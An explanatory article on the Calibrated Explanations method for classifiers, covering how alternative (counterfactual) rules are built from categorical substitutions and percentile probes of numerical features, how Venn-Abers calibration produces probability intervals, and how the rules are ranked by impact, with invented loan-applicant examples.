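# Counterfactual explanations of classifiers built from alternative feature values and ranked by impact

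## What a counterfactual explanation of a classifier is

A counterfactual explanation of a machine-learning model describes what the model would have predicted for a case if some facts about it had been different. Suppose a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant who rents a flat will probably be refused. A counterfactual explanation might be "if housing were owned, the probability of refusal would be 0.33". The number is the model's output for an imaginary applicant who owns a home but otherwise matches the real one.

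*Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that builds counterfactual rules by changing one feature at a time and sorts them by how much each changes the probability. A counterfactual rule pairs a condition that the case does not meet with the prediction the model would give if it did. These short rules are easy to misread, partly because researchers use "counterfactual" in two senses and partly because the probability in a rule is a corrected version of the one the model computed.

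### Classifiers and features

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a class, such as "refuse" or "grant". The description consists of features such as age, income and type of housing. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) divide features into numerical ones, whose possible values have an order (such as income), and categorical ones, whose values have no order (such as type of housing).

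Changing a numerical feature means adding or subtracting an amount, while changing a categorical feature means substituting one category for another (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026, *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*). Income can therefore change slightly, but there is no slight change from rented to owned housing. A categorical feature with four values has three alternatives, and a program can try all of them. A numerical feature usually has far too many alternatives to try, so any method has to pick a few values to represent the rest.

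Most classifiers compute a score before they return a class. The class is 1 if the score reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise. Class 1, the "positive" class, is the outcome the designers chose to track, whether or not it is desirable. Scores often lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities. Calibrated Explanations, in its original two-class form, explains the probability rather than the class because the probability carries more information. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same class.

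### One prediction or the whole model

An explanation can cover a single prediction (a local explanation) or the behaviour of the model in general (a global one). In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) give the example of a classifier that chooses an outing for a friend from the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. It picks the beach on every hot day, the mountain on a mild day for a climber or a freezing day for a skier, and the cinema otherwise.

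The classifier never picks the beach without heat, which is a global statement about its behavior. No similar statement holds for the mountain, because no single value is common to all the cases classified as mountain. We can still make a local statement about a climber on a mild day, for whom changing either the temperature or the activity alone, to any other value, changes the outing. This is true only of that case. The classifier does not need mild weather to pick the mountain, since it also picks it for a skier when it is freezing.

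Counterfactual rules are local, so a rule such as "If housing were owned, the probability of refusal would be 0.33" holds for one applicant. For another applicant, the same substitution might barely change the probability, or might move it in the other direction.

### Factual and counterfactual explanations

A local explanation can be factual or counterfactual. A factual explanation describes how the current feature values contribute to the prediction, while a counterfactual explanation describes what the classifier would predict if those values were different. Amgoud and Cooper match the two forms to the questions "why?" and "why not?". For example, a factual explanation is that Alice is not eligible for a loan because her annual income is $20,000, and a counterfactual explanation is that she would have been eligible if it had been $35,000.

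Calibrated Explanations produces both factual and counterfactual explanations for the same case. In one example from the 2023 paper, the calibrated model gives a patient a probability of diabetes of about 0.6. In the factual explanation, a glucose value above 106.5 contributes 0.11 towards "diabetic", while the patient's low age and a count of fewer than 6.5 pregnancies each contribute about 0.07 towards "non-diabetic". The counterfactual explanation lists alternative conditions and their probabilities instead of contributions. One of these conditions, glucose below 152.5, may be enough to change the prediction to "non-diabetic". Both explanations come from the same procedure of altering a feature and running the model again, so they are not independent evidence about the model.

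Neither form requires anyone to look inside the model. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) presents this as the main advantage of counterfactuals. The internal state of a modern model can involve millions of connected variables, which a layperson has little hope of following. A counterfactual describes only how the decision depends on external facts, such as income.

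### Two senses of "counterfactual"

In the strict sense, a counterfactual explanation is a smallest change to a case that alters its predicted class. Artelt and colleagues define it as the smallest change for which the classifier returns the desired class, according to a measure the user chooses. The idea goes back to the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, for whom "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible worlds closest to ours in which A holds.

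Ignatiev and colleagues apply this to classifiers by treating each possible case as a world and counting the features on which two cases differ. Their example has three yes-or-no features and a classifier that returns 1 if $x_3$ is on, or if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both on. The case $(1, 0, 0)$ therefore gets class 0. Of the three possible single-feature changes, switching on $x_2$ or $x_3$ gives class 1, while switching off $x_1$ leaves the class at 0. So the case has two nearest counterfactuals in the strict sense.

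In the loose sense, a counterfactual is any alternative feature value together with the prediction it leads to. "If $x_1$ were off, the class would still be 0" is a counterfactual, and it is useful to know that switching off $x_1$ alone would not change the class. A counterfactual can also describe a change in probability, such as a different feature value lowering the chance of refusal from 0.60 to 0.55.

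Both senses already appear in the 2017 paper by Wachter and colleagues, which later work routinely cites for the term. Their formal definition pairs the actual values and the score $p$ with other values and the score $p'$ that would have resulted, with everything else held constant. The definition is loose in that it does not require $p'$ to fall on the other side of any threshold. They then describe the ideal counterfactual as one that changes the values as little as possible, and add that several different counterfactuals will often be more informative than the single nearest one.

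Later authors mostly adopted the strict definition, though their software does not always meet it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) distinguishes "strong" counterfactuals, which are the nearest change, from "weak" ones, which are some point with a different class. Practical algorithms generally run a local search and return a weak one. Amgoud and Cooper argue that there is no single definition to meet. They list nine desirable properties of counterfactual explanations, prove that no method can have certain combinations of them, and identify five distinct types. But even their most lenient validity condition requires that putting the new values into the case changes its class, which the step from 0.60 to 0.55 does not do.

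The rules of Calibrated Explanations are counterfactual only in the loose sense. Löfström and colleagues (2023) counted any shift in the probability as an alternative outcome, whether or not the class changed, and acknowledged that for numerical features the method may not find the smallest value that makes a difference. In a footnote to the follow-up paper *Ensured*, Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary (2024) called the earlier terminology "too simplistic and somewhat misleading" and renamed the rules "alternative". They kept "counter-factual" for alternatives that change the predicted class, and called those that only weaken the prediction "semi-factual" and those that strengthen it "super-factual".

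The software changed at the same time. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of calibrated-explanations*, version 0.5.0 of the Python package, dated 15 October 2024, replaced the command `explain_counterfactual` with `explore_alternatives` because the old name was ambiguous. The old command remained as a synonym until version 0.11.0 removed it. "Counterfactual rule" in the older papers therefore means the same thing as "alternative rule" in the newer ones. The new name is better because a reader who knows the strict definition will expect every "counterfactual" to flip the decision, and many of these rules do not.

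### Why the probabilities need calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.9 should turn out positive. Many classifiers are not well calibrated, including some that classify cases very accurately.

Poor calibration can be a serious problem for someone who reads changes in probability, though it may not matter much to someone who reads only the class. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 70% of the cases a model scores at 0.9 are positive, 55% of those it scores at 0.6, and 30% of those it scores at 0.4. One rule would raise an applicant's score from 0.6 to 0.9 and another would lower it from 0.6 to 0.4, so the first appears to have the larger effect, 0.30 against 0.20. Measured by the share of cases that are positive at each score, the first effect is 0.15 and the second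 is 0.25. The uncalibrated scores exaggerate the first effect, understate the second and put the two rules in the wrong order.

Löfström and colleagues calibrate the model before explaining it. Their core assumption is that explaining a poorly calibrated model is of doubtful value for decisions, because the explanation will mislead people about reality. This is reasonable if the user wants to know about the outcome, such as whether a patient is ill, but less clearly right if the user wants to know about the software. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with a raw score above 0.5, and calibration maps that 0.5 to 0.4. A rule that reports a probability of 0.45, which looks low enough for approval, could then describe an applicant whom the bank would still refuse.

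### Venn-Abers calibration, step by step

The calibration technique is the Venn-Abers predictor, which Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, based on the older method of isotonic regression. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It assumes only that a higher score should not mean a lower probability, and the data determine the shape of the curve.

The fitting procedure sorts the cases by score and gives each one its own label, 0 or 1, as a provisional value. Wherever a value is higher than the one to its right, the procedure pools the two and replaces both with their average. It repeats this step, pooling groups where necessary, until the values never decrease from left to right. Each final value is the share of positive labels in its pool.

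Fitting this function once and reading off probabilities is an established method, but researchers had found that it sometimes produces badly calibrated results. Vovk and Petej's remedy was to fit it twice for every new case, once for each label the case might have. Their original version also retrained the classifier each time. Calibrated Explanations uses a cheaper variant, which Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, introduced and in which the classifier stays fixed:

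1. Split the labelled data into a proper training set and a calibration set, and train the classifier on the training set alone.
2. Compute the classifier's score for every calibration case and for the new case.
3. Add the new case to the calibration set with label 0, fit the isotonic function, and read off its value at the new case's score. This is $p_0$.
4. Change the new case's label to 1, fit again, and read off $p_1$.
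5. Report the interval $[p_0, p_1]$ as the lower and upper probability that the case is positive.

An invented calibration set of eight cases shows the procedure at work. The new case has a score of 0.5.

| Score | Label | Fitted value if the new case is 0 | Fitted value if the new case is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
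| **0.5 (new)** | **0 or 1** | **1/3** | **2/3** |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With label 0, the new case joins the two cases just below it, whose labels are 1 and 0, so one of the three is positive and $p_0 = 1/3$. With label 1, it joins the two cases just above it, so two of the three are positive and $p_1 = 2/3$. The interval is wide because one extra label makes a large difference when there are only eight calibration cases. With a large calibration set, the two numbers are usually close together, and Löfström and colleagues interpret the width as a measure of how uncertain the probability is. The new score affects the interval only through its rank among the calibration scores, so any score strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 would give the same interval. A change to the case that moves its score within that gap would therefore appear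 to have no effect.

Sorting rules is easier with one number than with two. Vovk and Petej merge the interval with the formula

$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}$$

For the interval $[0.55, 0.65]$ this gives $0.65 / (1 - 0.55 + 0.65) = 0.65 / 1.10 = 0.591$, slightly below the midpoint of 0.60. We can treat $1 - p_0 = 0.45$ as a weight for label 0 and $p_1 = 0.65$ as a weight for label 1. Dividing each weight by their total, 1.10, gives probabilities that add up to 1.

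The formula can also be justified by worst-case loss. If the label turns out to be 0, $p_0$ was the appropriate forecast, and using $p$ instead increases the logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for probability forecasts, by $\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p}$. If the label turns out to be 1, $p_1$ was the appropriate forecast, and the increase is $\ln\frac{p_1}{p}$. The merged value minimizes the larger of the two increases by making them equal. In the example, both equal $\ln 1.10$.

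Merging moves every probability towards 0.5, and moves it further when the interval is wider. The merged value's distance from 0.5 is the midpoint's distance from 0.5 divided by one plus the interval's width. The intervals $[0.40, 0.80]$ and $[0.55, 0.65]$ have the same midpoint, but the first merges to 0.571 and the second to 0.591. The merged values differ by 0.02 only because the first probability is less certain.

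Vovk and Petej proved a guarantee for the pair of numbers. If the calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution, one of the two is perfectly calibrated: $p_0$ when the true label is 0 and $p_1$ when it is 1. Nobody knows which applies when the prediction is made. Calibration is a property of averages over many cases, so the interval may not contain the true probability for a particular case, although *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes it as guaranteed to. Vovk and Petej point out that a predictor can be calibrated while ignoring every feature. With 99 calibration cases, 30 of them positive, such a predictor would give everyone the interval $[0.30, 0.31]$, including a patient with every sign of the disease.

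The merged number has no guarantee, though it does well in practice. Vovk and colleagues tested it on part of the Adult data set, a common benchmark, with 4,000 training cases, 1,000 calibration cases and six learning algorithms. For all six, it had a lower logarithmic loss than Platt scaling, a standard alternative that fits an S-shaped curve. A single isotonic fit had infinite loss each time, because it sometimes assigned a probability of exactly 0 to an outcome that then occurred. Vovk and Petej still advised against discarding the interval, since its width is informative. Calibrated Explanations keeps both, attaching an interval and a merged probability to each rule. In the package's documentation, *Calibrated interval semantics* cautions against presenting a rule's interval as a formal guarantee, because it belongs to an altered copy of a case.

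## How the rules are formed for categorical and numerical features

Calibrated Explanations forms its rules by copying the case, replacing one feature value in the copy with an alternative, and running the copy through the model and the calibrator. A rule for a categorical feature gives the result from one such copy, while a rule for a numerical feature gives the average of the results from three.

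The running example, whose numbers are invented, is a loan applicant who rents a flat and has an income of 32 (thousand a year). The positive class is "refuse loan". The calibrated model gives refusal a probability interval of $[0.55, 0.65]$, whose bounds merge into a single probability of 0.591.

### The procedure

Löfström and colleagues first defined the procedure for factual explanations and then changed the conditions to get counterfactual ones. For a model with two classes, the counterfactual version goes like this:

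1. Compute the probability interval and the merged probability for the case as it is. This is the base prediction.
2. Divide the features into categorical and numerical ones. For each numerical feature, cut the range into bins with a discretizer, a procedure that chooses the thresholds between bins.
3. For each categorical feature, substitute every category other than the case's own, one at a time. Each substitution gives one rule, with a condition such as "housing = owns".
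4. For each numerical feature, find the bin that contains the case's value. Collect all the calibration values below that bin, take their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and probe the model at those three values. Average the results to get one rule, with a condition such as "income < 28".
5. Do the same with the calibration values above the bin, which gives a second rule, such as "income > 40".
6. Drop any rule whose interval is the same as the base interval.

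Let $x_{f \to v}$ stand for the case with feature $f$ set to the value $v$ and everything else unchanged. A categorical rule has the interval $[p_0(x_{f \to v}),\ p_1(x_{f \to v})]$ exactly as the calibrator returns it. A numerical rule with probe values $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ has the interval $[\bar p_0, \bar p_1]$, where

$$\bar p_0 = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} p_0(x_{f \to v_j}), \qquad \bar p_1 = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} p_1(x_{f \to v_j})$$

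The procedure involves no random sampling, so the same case, model and calibration set always give the same rules. Löfström and colleagues contrast this with LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for estimating how much each feature contributes to a prediction, which create large sets of altered cases. LIME in particular is sensitive to how it alters them, so its explanations can be unstable. Calibrated Explanations takes its alternative values from the calibration set, which keeps each probe within the range of the data, at least for the one feature changed.

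### One rule for each alternative category

Housing has three categories in the example. The applicant rents, so there are two alternatives to try. The probe with "owns" gives the interval $[0.30, 0.34]$ and the probe with "lives with family" gives $[0.35, 0.55]$. Merging these with the formula from the previous section gives

$$\frac{0.34}{1 - 0.30 + 0.34} = 0.327 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.55}{1 - 0.35 + 0.55} = 0.458$$

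The first rule is "if housing were owned, the probability of refusal would be 0.327", and the second is "if the applicant lived with family, the probability of refusal would be 0.458".

An alternative design would average the two results into a single rule, "housing is not rented", which in the example would give 0.393 with an interval of $[0.325, 0.445]$. But an applicant who does not rent must either own a home or live with family, and the average matches neither option. It also hides that the model's predictions are far less certain for applicants who live with family (an interval 0.20 wide) than for owners (0.04).

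The average can hide large effects that cancel out. Suppose there were a fourth category, "temporary accommodation", with a probability of refusal of 0.85. The average over the three alternatives would then be 0.545, close to the base prediction of 0.591, and housing would appear to matter little, even though one alternative would raise the probability a lot and another would lower it just as much. Because categories have no order, there is no reason to expect any two alternatives to have similar effects and no natural way to group them before averaging.

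The 2023 paper is inconsistent about whether a categorical feature gets a single rule or one for each alternative value. Its definition of the counterfactual conditions uses a "not equal" sign for categorical features, which suggests a single rule per feature. A few sentences later, it says that defining a rule for each alternative value is trivial, since the procedure has already computed an interval for each. Its later description of the plots explicitly states that each alternative category gets its own rule.

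The "not equal" sign probably comes from the way the paper forms its counterfactual conditions, which is by negating the factual ones. The factual condition is "housing = rents", so its negation is "housing ≠ rents". The paper's categorical example, which uses the 1984 voting records of members of the US Congress, doesn't help to settle which version is right. Every feature in it is either 0 or 1, so "not 1" and "0" are the same condition.

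Everything published since points to one rule per category. *Ensured* (Löfström and colleagues) describes an explanation as pointing to an alternative feature value that results in an alternative prediction. According to the package's documentation (Calibrated Explanations, *Explanation Structures*), the program tries all other categories. The code (Calibrated Explanations, *Source code for calibrated_explanations.explanations.explanation*) removes the case's own category from the list of values, loops over the rest, and writes each condition with an equals sign. Anyone who implements the method from the "not equal" definition alone will get rules that differ from the package's whenever a feature has three or more categories.

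### Which features count as categorical

According to Calibrated Explanations' *Source code for calibrated_explanations.core.calibrated_explainer*, the main explainer class treats a feature as categorical only if the user lists it as such or supplies names for its categories. It treats every other feature as numerical.

The default is easy to overlook because data sets often store categories as numbers. If a data set codes four types of housing as 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the user doesn't declare the feature as categorical, the discretizer will look for thresholds among the codes. It might then produce a rule for "housing > 1.50", which averages over the categories with the higher codes. This rule has the same problem as the "not equal" rules, but the problem is harder to notice.

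Some numerical features can reasonably be treated as categorical. In their experiments, Löfström and colleagues did this for any feature with fewer than ten distinct values. For example, the number of children, with values from 0 to 6, would then give up to six rules, one for each value other than the instance's own. Each rule describes an exact value and involves no averaging. The drawback is a longer list, in which readers have to notice for themselves that the rules for 3, 4 and 5 children form a trend.

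### Cutting a numerical range into bins

For a numerical feature, the method first sets thresholds that divide the values into ranges. For classification, the package does this by default with an entropy-based discretizer, which Löfström and colleagues took from LIME. The discretizer places the thresholds where they separate the classes as cleanly as possible.

Entropy measures how mixed a group is. If a share $q$ of the group belongs to class 1, the entropy is

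$$H(q) = -q \log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

Entropy is 0 when all members of a group have the same class and 1 when the group is evenly divided between two classes. A threshold splits a group into two parts, and its information gain is the entropy of the whole group minus the average entropy of the parts, weighted by their size. According to the documentation of Feature-engine, a Python library for preparing data, a decision tree evaluates every possible cut-point, keeps the one with the largest gain, and repeats the search within each part.

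Suppose the calibration set contains 14 applicants (a real one would be much larger). The table groups their incomes into the bins the discretizer will produce.

| Income | Calibration values | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Below 28 | 20, 22, 25, 27 | 4 of 4 |
| 28 to 40 | 29, 33, 36, 38 | 2 of 4 (those with 33 and 38) |
| Above 40 | 42, 46, 50, 58, 70, 120 | 0 of 6 |

The bank refused six of the 14 applicants, so the entropy of the whole group is 0.985. A cut at 40, halfway between 38 and 42, puts eight applicants below it, including all six who were refused, and the entropy of these eight is 0.811. The six above the cut all have the same label, so their entropy is 0. The weighted average is $\frac{8}{14} \times 0.811 = 0.464$ and the gain is 0.522. A cut at 28 would gain 0.470, and every other cut gains less. The discretizer therefore cuts at 40 first.

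The discretizer then searches among the eight applicants below 40. The best cut is at 28, which splits them into a group of four with an entropy of 0 and a group of four with an entropy of 1, for an average of 0.5 and a gain of 0.311. If it stops here, the thresholds are 28 and 40, and the applicant's income of 32 lies between them.

These thresholds come from income alone and are the same for every applicant. They mark the incomes at which refusal becomes more or less common in the whole calibration set, but this applicant's probability may change at different incomes. The model's prediction for a tenant with a long credit history might be very different at an income of 35 than at 30, and the discretizer could not detect this.

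The package's `condition_source` setting controls which classes the discretizer separates. Its options are "observed" and "prediction", and the default has been "prediction" since version 0.10.3. Judging by the names, the thresholds used to follow the recorded outcomes by default and now follow the model's predictions. This seems like an improvement for anyone who wants to understand the model, since a threshold where outcomes change is of little use if the model's predictions don't change there.

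### Probing beyond the thresholds

The program next chooses values to try on each side of the applicant's bin. The calibration incomes below 28 are 20, 22, 25 and 27, and their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are 21.5, 23.5 and 25.5. The same percentiles for the six incomes above 40 are 47, 54 and 67. The program makes six copies of the applicant, one with each of the six percentile values as its income, and runs them through the model and the calibrator.

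Suppose the three probes on each side agree. Those below 28 all give $[0.85, 0.95]$, and those above 40 all give $[0.44, 0.48]$. The merged values are

$$\frac{0.95}{1 - 0.85 + 0.95} = 0.864 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.48}{1 - 0.44 + 0.48} = 0.462$$

This completes the applicant's rules, which the table lists in the order in which the procedure produced them. (The next section deals with how the package sorts them.)

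| Condition | Probes | Probability interval | Merged probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base prediction) | – | [0.55, 0.65] | 0.591 |
| Housing = owns | 1 | [0.30, 0.34] | 0.327 |
| Housing = lives with family | 1 | [0.35, 0.55] | 0.458 |
| Income < 28 | 3 | [0.85, 0.95] | 0.864 |
| Income > 40 | 3 | [0.44, 0.48] | 0.462 |

A numerical condition covers more values than the program has tried. The rule "income > 40" comes from incomes of 47, 54 and 67, so it is not evidence about an income of 41, and it doesn't directly use the highest calibration income, 120. Using percentiles prevents a few extreme values from dominating the result. Because percentiles interpolate between neighbouring values, the program may also probe values that nobody has. This is harmless for income, but for a count, such as the number of pregnancies, the program might probe the model at 2.5.

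The conditions also ignore any thresholds further out. Suppose a second applicant has an income of 22, which lies in the lowest bin. The only income rule for this person is "income > 28", which covers both upper bins. The calibration incomes above 28 run from 29 to 120, with percentiles of 36.5, 44 and 56. One of these three probes lies in the middle bin, where the bank refused half of the applicants, and two lie in the top bin, where it refused none. The rule therefore averages across two groups that the discretizer had separated.

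The probes on one side will rarely agree exactly. Suppose the incomes of 47, 54 and 67 had given the intervals $[0.50, 0.56]$, $[0.44, 0.48]$ and $[0.38, 0.40]$. The lower and upper ends still average 0.44 and 0.48, so the rule would show the same interval as before, even though the first probe remains above 0.5. The code merges each interval into a probability and then averages the three, which gives $(0.528 + 0.462 + 0.392)/3 = 0.461$, whereas merging the averaged interval would give 0.462. The difference is tiny here, but for numerical rules, values recomputed from a printed interval may not exactly match the package's.

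### Why there are two numerical rules and not one

The two income rules could be combined into one for "income outside the range 28 to 40", but for many features a combined rule would be close to useless. If the probability were 0.2 for low values and 0.9 for high ones, the combined rule would give 0.55, which applies to neither.

The loan example shows the same problem. The average of 0.864 and 0.462 is 0.663, which is higher than the base prediction of 0.591. A user who saw only this average would conclude that a change in income makes refusal more likely, even though a higher income makes it less likely.

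For factual explanations, Löfström and colleagues allowed only one threshold per rule, the one closest to the case's value. With two thresholds, as in "0 < feature ≤ 2", the rule's weight would compare the case with everything outside that range. The probabilities below 0 may differ a lot from those above 2, so their average would be hard to interpret. Counterfactual explanations can keep both thresholds because values below the range and values above it can have separate rules.

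This is why factual and counterfactual explanations use different discretizers. The factual discretizer is binary and makes a single cut, while the counterfactual one can make several. For the diabetes patient in the 2023 paper, the factual condition was "glucose > 106.5" and the counterfactual one was "glucose < 152.5". With only the cut at 106.5, the counterfactual rule would have described a much larger change. The additional cuts also allowed a second rule, in which even higher glucose makes diabetes more likely.

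Löfström and colleagues take the rule for glucose below 152.5 to mean that even a small reduction may be enough to change the prediction. This claim is stronger than the procedure supports, because the rule's probability is an average over the quartiles of all calibration values below 152.5, and most of those are probably well below it. The values tested therefore need not be close to the patient's value, even though the threshold is. A small reduction might be enough, but one would have to run the model at, say, 150 to find out.

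### Choosing a threshold or a value by hand

The package has a function that lets users add a rule to an existing explanation at a boundary they choose, rather than one set by the discretizer. If the applicant expects a promotion, they could ask for "income > 45". The program then takes the calibration incomes above 45, finds their percentiles, and averages the probes as before. For categorical features, the function gives a warning instead of adding a rule, because the explanation already includes all the alternatives.

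An added rule still covers a whole range, so "income > 45" does not show what happens at exactly 45. The simplest way to find out is to copy the case, set the income to 45 and use the package to compute the calibrated probability and its interval. This calculation tests a single value without averaging, and it is the same one that produces a categorical rule.

A user could also replace the default percentiles (the 25th, 50th and 75th) with others, such as the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th, to cover each side more evenly. This would change the averages, so two explanations of the same case are comparable only if they use the same percentiles.

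The package rounds the threshold in each printed condition to two decimals. This is fine for income in thousands but not for a feature measured in thousandths, where a threshold of 0.004 would appear as "feature < 0.00". The probability is unaffected because the calculation uses the exact threshold, but the printed condition would make no sense. Rescaling such features before training the model avoids this.

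### When the procedure makes no rule

A numerical feature gives at most two rules, one for lower values and one for higher values. The code makes each rule only if at least one calibration value lies on that side of the person's bin. The applicant with an income of 22 has no rule for lower incomes because their bin is the lowest, and a person in the top bin would have no rule for higher ones. This can be frustrating for someone with an unusually high or low value, since they may want to know about the missing direction. But the calibration set has no values there, so any value the program tried would be a guess.

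A feature that has the same value throughout the calibration set gives no rules, because there is no alternative value to try. The package detects such features at the start and ignores them. Users can also exclude other features, such as ones that nobody could change.

Finally, the code skips a rule if the change makes no difference, meaning that both ends of the rule's interval exactly match those of the base interval. There is no minimum size for the change, so a rule stays in even if it moves one end of the interval by only 0.001, or changes the interval's width without moving the merged probability.

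An exact match is more common than expected, because a probe can change the model's score without moving it to a different step of the isotonic function. A missing rule can therefore mean either that the feature has no effect on the model's score or that calibration has removed the effect. The list of rules looks the same in both cases. Small calibration sets produce fewer, wider steps, so they are more likely to hide an effect. A user can distinguish the two cases by comparing the uncalibrated scores, which the package returns on request.

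### More than two classes

With two classes, every rule gives the probability of the positive class, whichever class the model predicts. With three or more, there is no single positive class, so the rules give the probability of the class predicted for the original case. The package computes that class's probability for every probe, even if the model would assign the probe to a different class.

Suppose the bank's model can grant a loan, refuse it, or refer it to a loan officer, and it predicts "refer" for the applicant with a probability of 0.50. A rule might be that if the applicant owned a home, the probability of "refer" would be 0.30. The rule shows only that "refer" would become less likely, not whether the remaining 0.70 would belong mostly to "grant" or mostly to "refuse", which is an important difference to the applicant.

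With several classes, a lower probability therefore always weakens the model's prediction, but with two classes it does so only if the model predicts the positive class. For example, if an applicant's probability of refusal is 0.30, the model predicts that the bank will grant the loan, and a rule that lowers the probability to 0.10 strengthens that prediction.

The package has an experimental option that produces one explanation for each class. For the three-class bank, it would show separately how home ownership affects "grant", "refuse" and "refer". This would resolve the ambiguity, but the user would have to read three lists of rules instead of one.

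Löfström (2023) extended the method to regression, in which the model predicts a number, such as a house price, rather than a class. The extension keeps both factual and counterfactual explanations, which can explain either the predicted number or the probability that the true number is below a threshold the user chooses. The rules have the same form as in classification, with one condition per alternative category and up to two per numerical feature. An entropy-based discretizer works by separating classes, so the package switches to a different discretizer for regression.

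### What the rules cost to compute

Each probe requires one call to the model, to get the score, and one lookup in the calibrator, to turn the score into an interval. The calibrator does most of its work in advance. It sorts the calibration scores once, which takes time proportional to $l \log l$ for a calibration set of $l$ cases, and each lookup afterwards takes time proportional to $\log l$. Löfström and colleagues give the total for the lookups as

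$$O(|F| \cdot i \cdot \log l)$$

where $|F|$ is the number of features and $i$ is the number of probes per feature. With 1,000 calibration cases, $\log_2 l$ is about 10, so a lookup is almost free. The model calls usually dominate, and how long they take depends entirely on the model.

In the loan example, housing needs two probes and income needs six. Including the base prediction, the total is nine model calls and nine lookups. A more realistic model with 20 numerical features and five categorical features of four values each would need $20 \times 6 + 5 \times 3 = 135$ probes. Doubling the number of features of each kind doubles the number of probes, because the procedure never tries features in combination. SHAP is based on considering all possible combinations of features, and the 2023 paper describes it as computationally intensive when there are many features.

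A categorical feature needs a probe for every alternative value, whereas a numerical feature needs at most six, no matter how many distinct values it has. If the bank's model used 5,000 postcodes, the program would make 4,999 probes for that feature and could return nearly as many rules. A user would do better to group the postcodes into regions before training the model, or to leave the feature out of the explanation. Conjunctive rules, which change two or more features at once, need further probes, and the package builds them only on request.

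## How the rules are ranked by their impact

Calibrated Explanations sorts its rules by impact, which is the distance between a rule's probability and the base prediction. In the loan example, the base prediction is 0.591 and the rule "housing = owns" has a probability of 0.327, so its impact is 0.264.

The order of the rules matters because the list can be long. A factual explanation has one rule per feature, but Löfström and colleagues designed counterfactual explanations to create as many rules as possible. A model with 20 numerical features and five categorical features of four values each can produce $20 \times 2 + 5 \times 3 = 55$ rules for a single case, and conjunctive rules add many more. Users can limit a plot to the first few rules, and many people will read only the first few of a full list.

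### Two ways to measure impact

The 2023 paper sorts counterfactual rules by a number that belongs to the feature rather than to the rule. This feature weight is the base prediction minus the average prediction over the feature's alternatives:

$$w_f = p - \frac{1}{|V_f| - 1}\sum_{v} p_{f \to v}$$

Here $p$ is the base prediction, $V_f$ is the set of values (or groups of values) that feature $f$ can take, and the sum covers all of them except the case's own. Housing has two alternatives, and income has two groups of values outside the applicant's bin, so the weights are

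$$w_{\text{housing}} = 0.591 - \frac{0.327 + 0.458}{2} = 0.198 \qquad w_{\text{income}} = 0.591 - \frac{0.864 + 0.462}{2} = -0.072$$

The paper describes this as sorting by "impact, i.e., the distance to $p$", but the equation matches that description only when a feature has a single alternative. With two or more, the feature weight measures the distance to an average, which may not be close to any of the rules. Perhaps the authors meant the equation to apply to each rule separately, but as printed, it sorts whole features.

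The current code from Calibrated Explanations does calculate a separate number for each rule. It subtracts the base prediction from the rule's probability and sorts by the absolute size of the difference. The two methods order the loan rules very differently:

| Rule | Probability of refusal | Change from base | Place by rule | Feature weight | Place by feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income < 28 | 0.864 | +0.273 | 1 | −0.072 | 3 or 4 |
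| Housing = owns | 0.327 | −0.264 | 2 | 0.198 | 1 or 2 |
| Housing = lives with family | 0.458 | −0.133 | 3 | 0.198 | 1 or 2 |
| Income > 40 | 0.462 | −0.129 | 4 | −0.072 | 3 or 4 |

The rule with the largest effect, "income < 28", drops into the bottom half of the ranking when the method sorts by feature weight, because its effect and that of the rule for higher incomes partly cancel in the average. Rules about the same feature also get the same weight, so they tie in the last column.

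Sorting by rule makes more sense for a list of rules, since people read each one separately. The feature weight instead measures how much the prediction depends on the applicant's current housing compared with the average alternative. It suits a factual explanation, where a numerical feature has only one threshold and therefore only one group of alternatives.

Sorting by rule can favour features with many categories, because each category gets its own rule and so another chance of an extreme probability. If the bank's model used hundreds of postcodes, the first ten rules might all be about postcodes, even if most postcodes made little difference.

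Small differences in impact are also unreliable. The top two loan rules have impacts of 0.273 and 0.264, which depend on a base prediction that could reasonably be anywhere between 0.55 and 0.65. If the base were 0.600 instead of 0.591, the two impacts would swap and home ownership would rank first. The third and fourth rules are even closer in impact, and their probability intervals overlap.

### How the package applies the order

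If two rules have exactly the same impact, the code orders them by the width of their intervals. The sorting function lists rules from lowest impact to highest, and tied rules from narrowest interval to widest. The program then reverses the whole list before printing it, so the tied rule with the wider interval, which is the less certain one, comes first. Most users would probably want the opposite. In the package's prose summaries, the code orders tied rules alphabetically instead.

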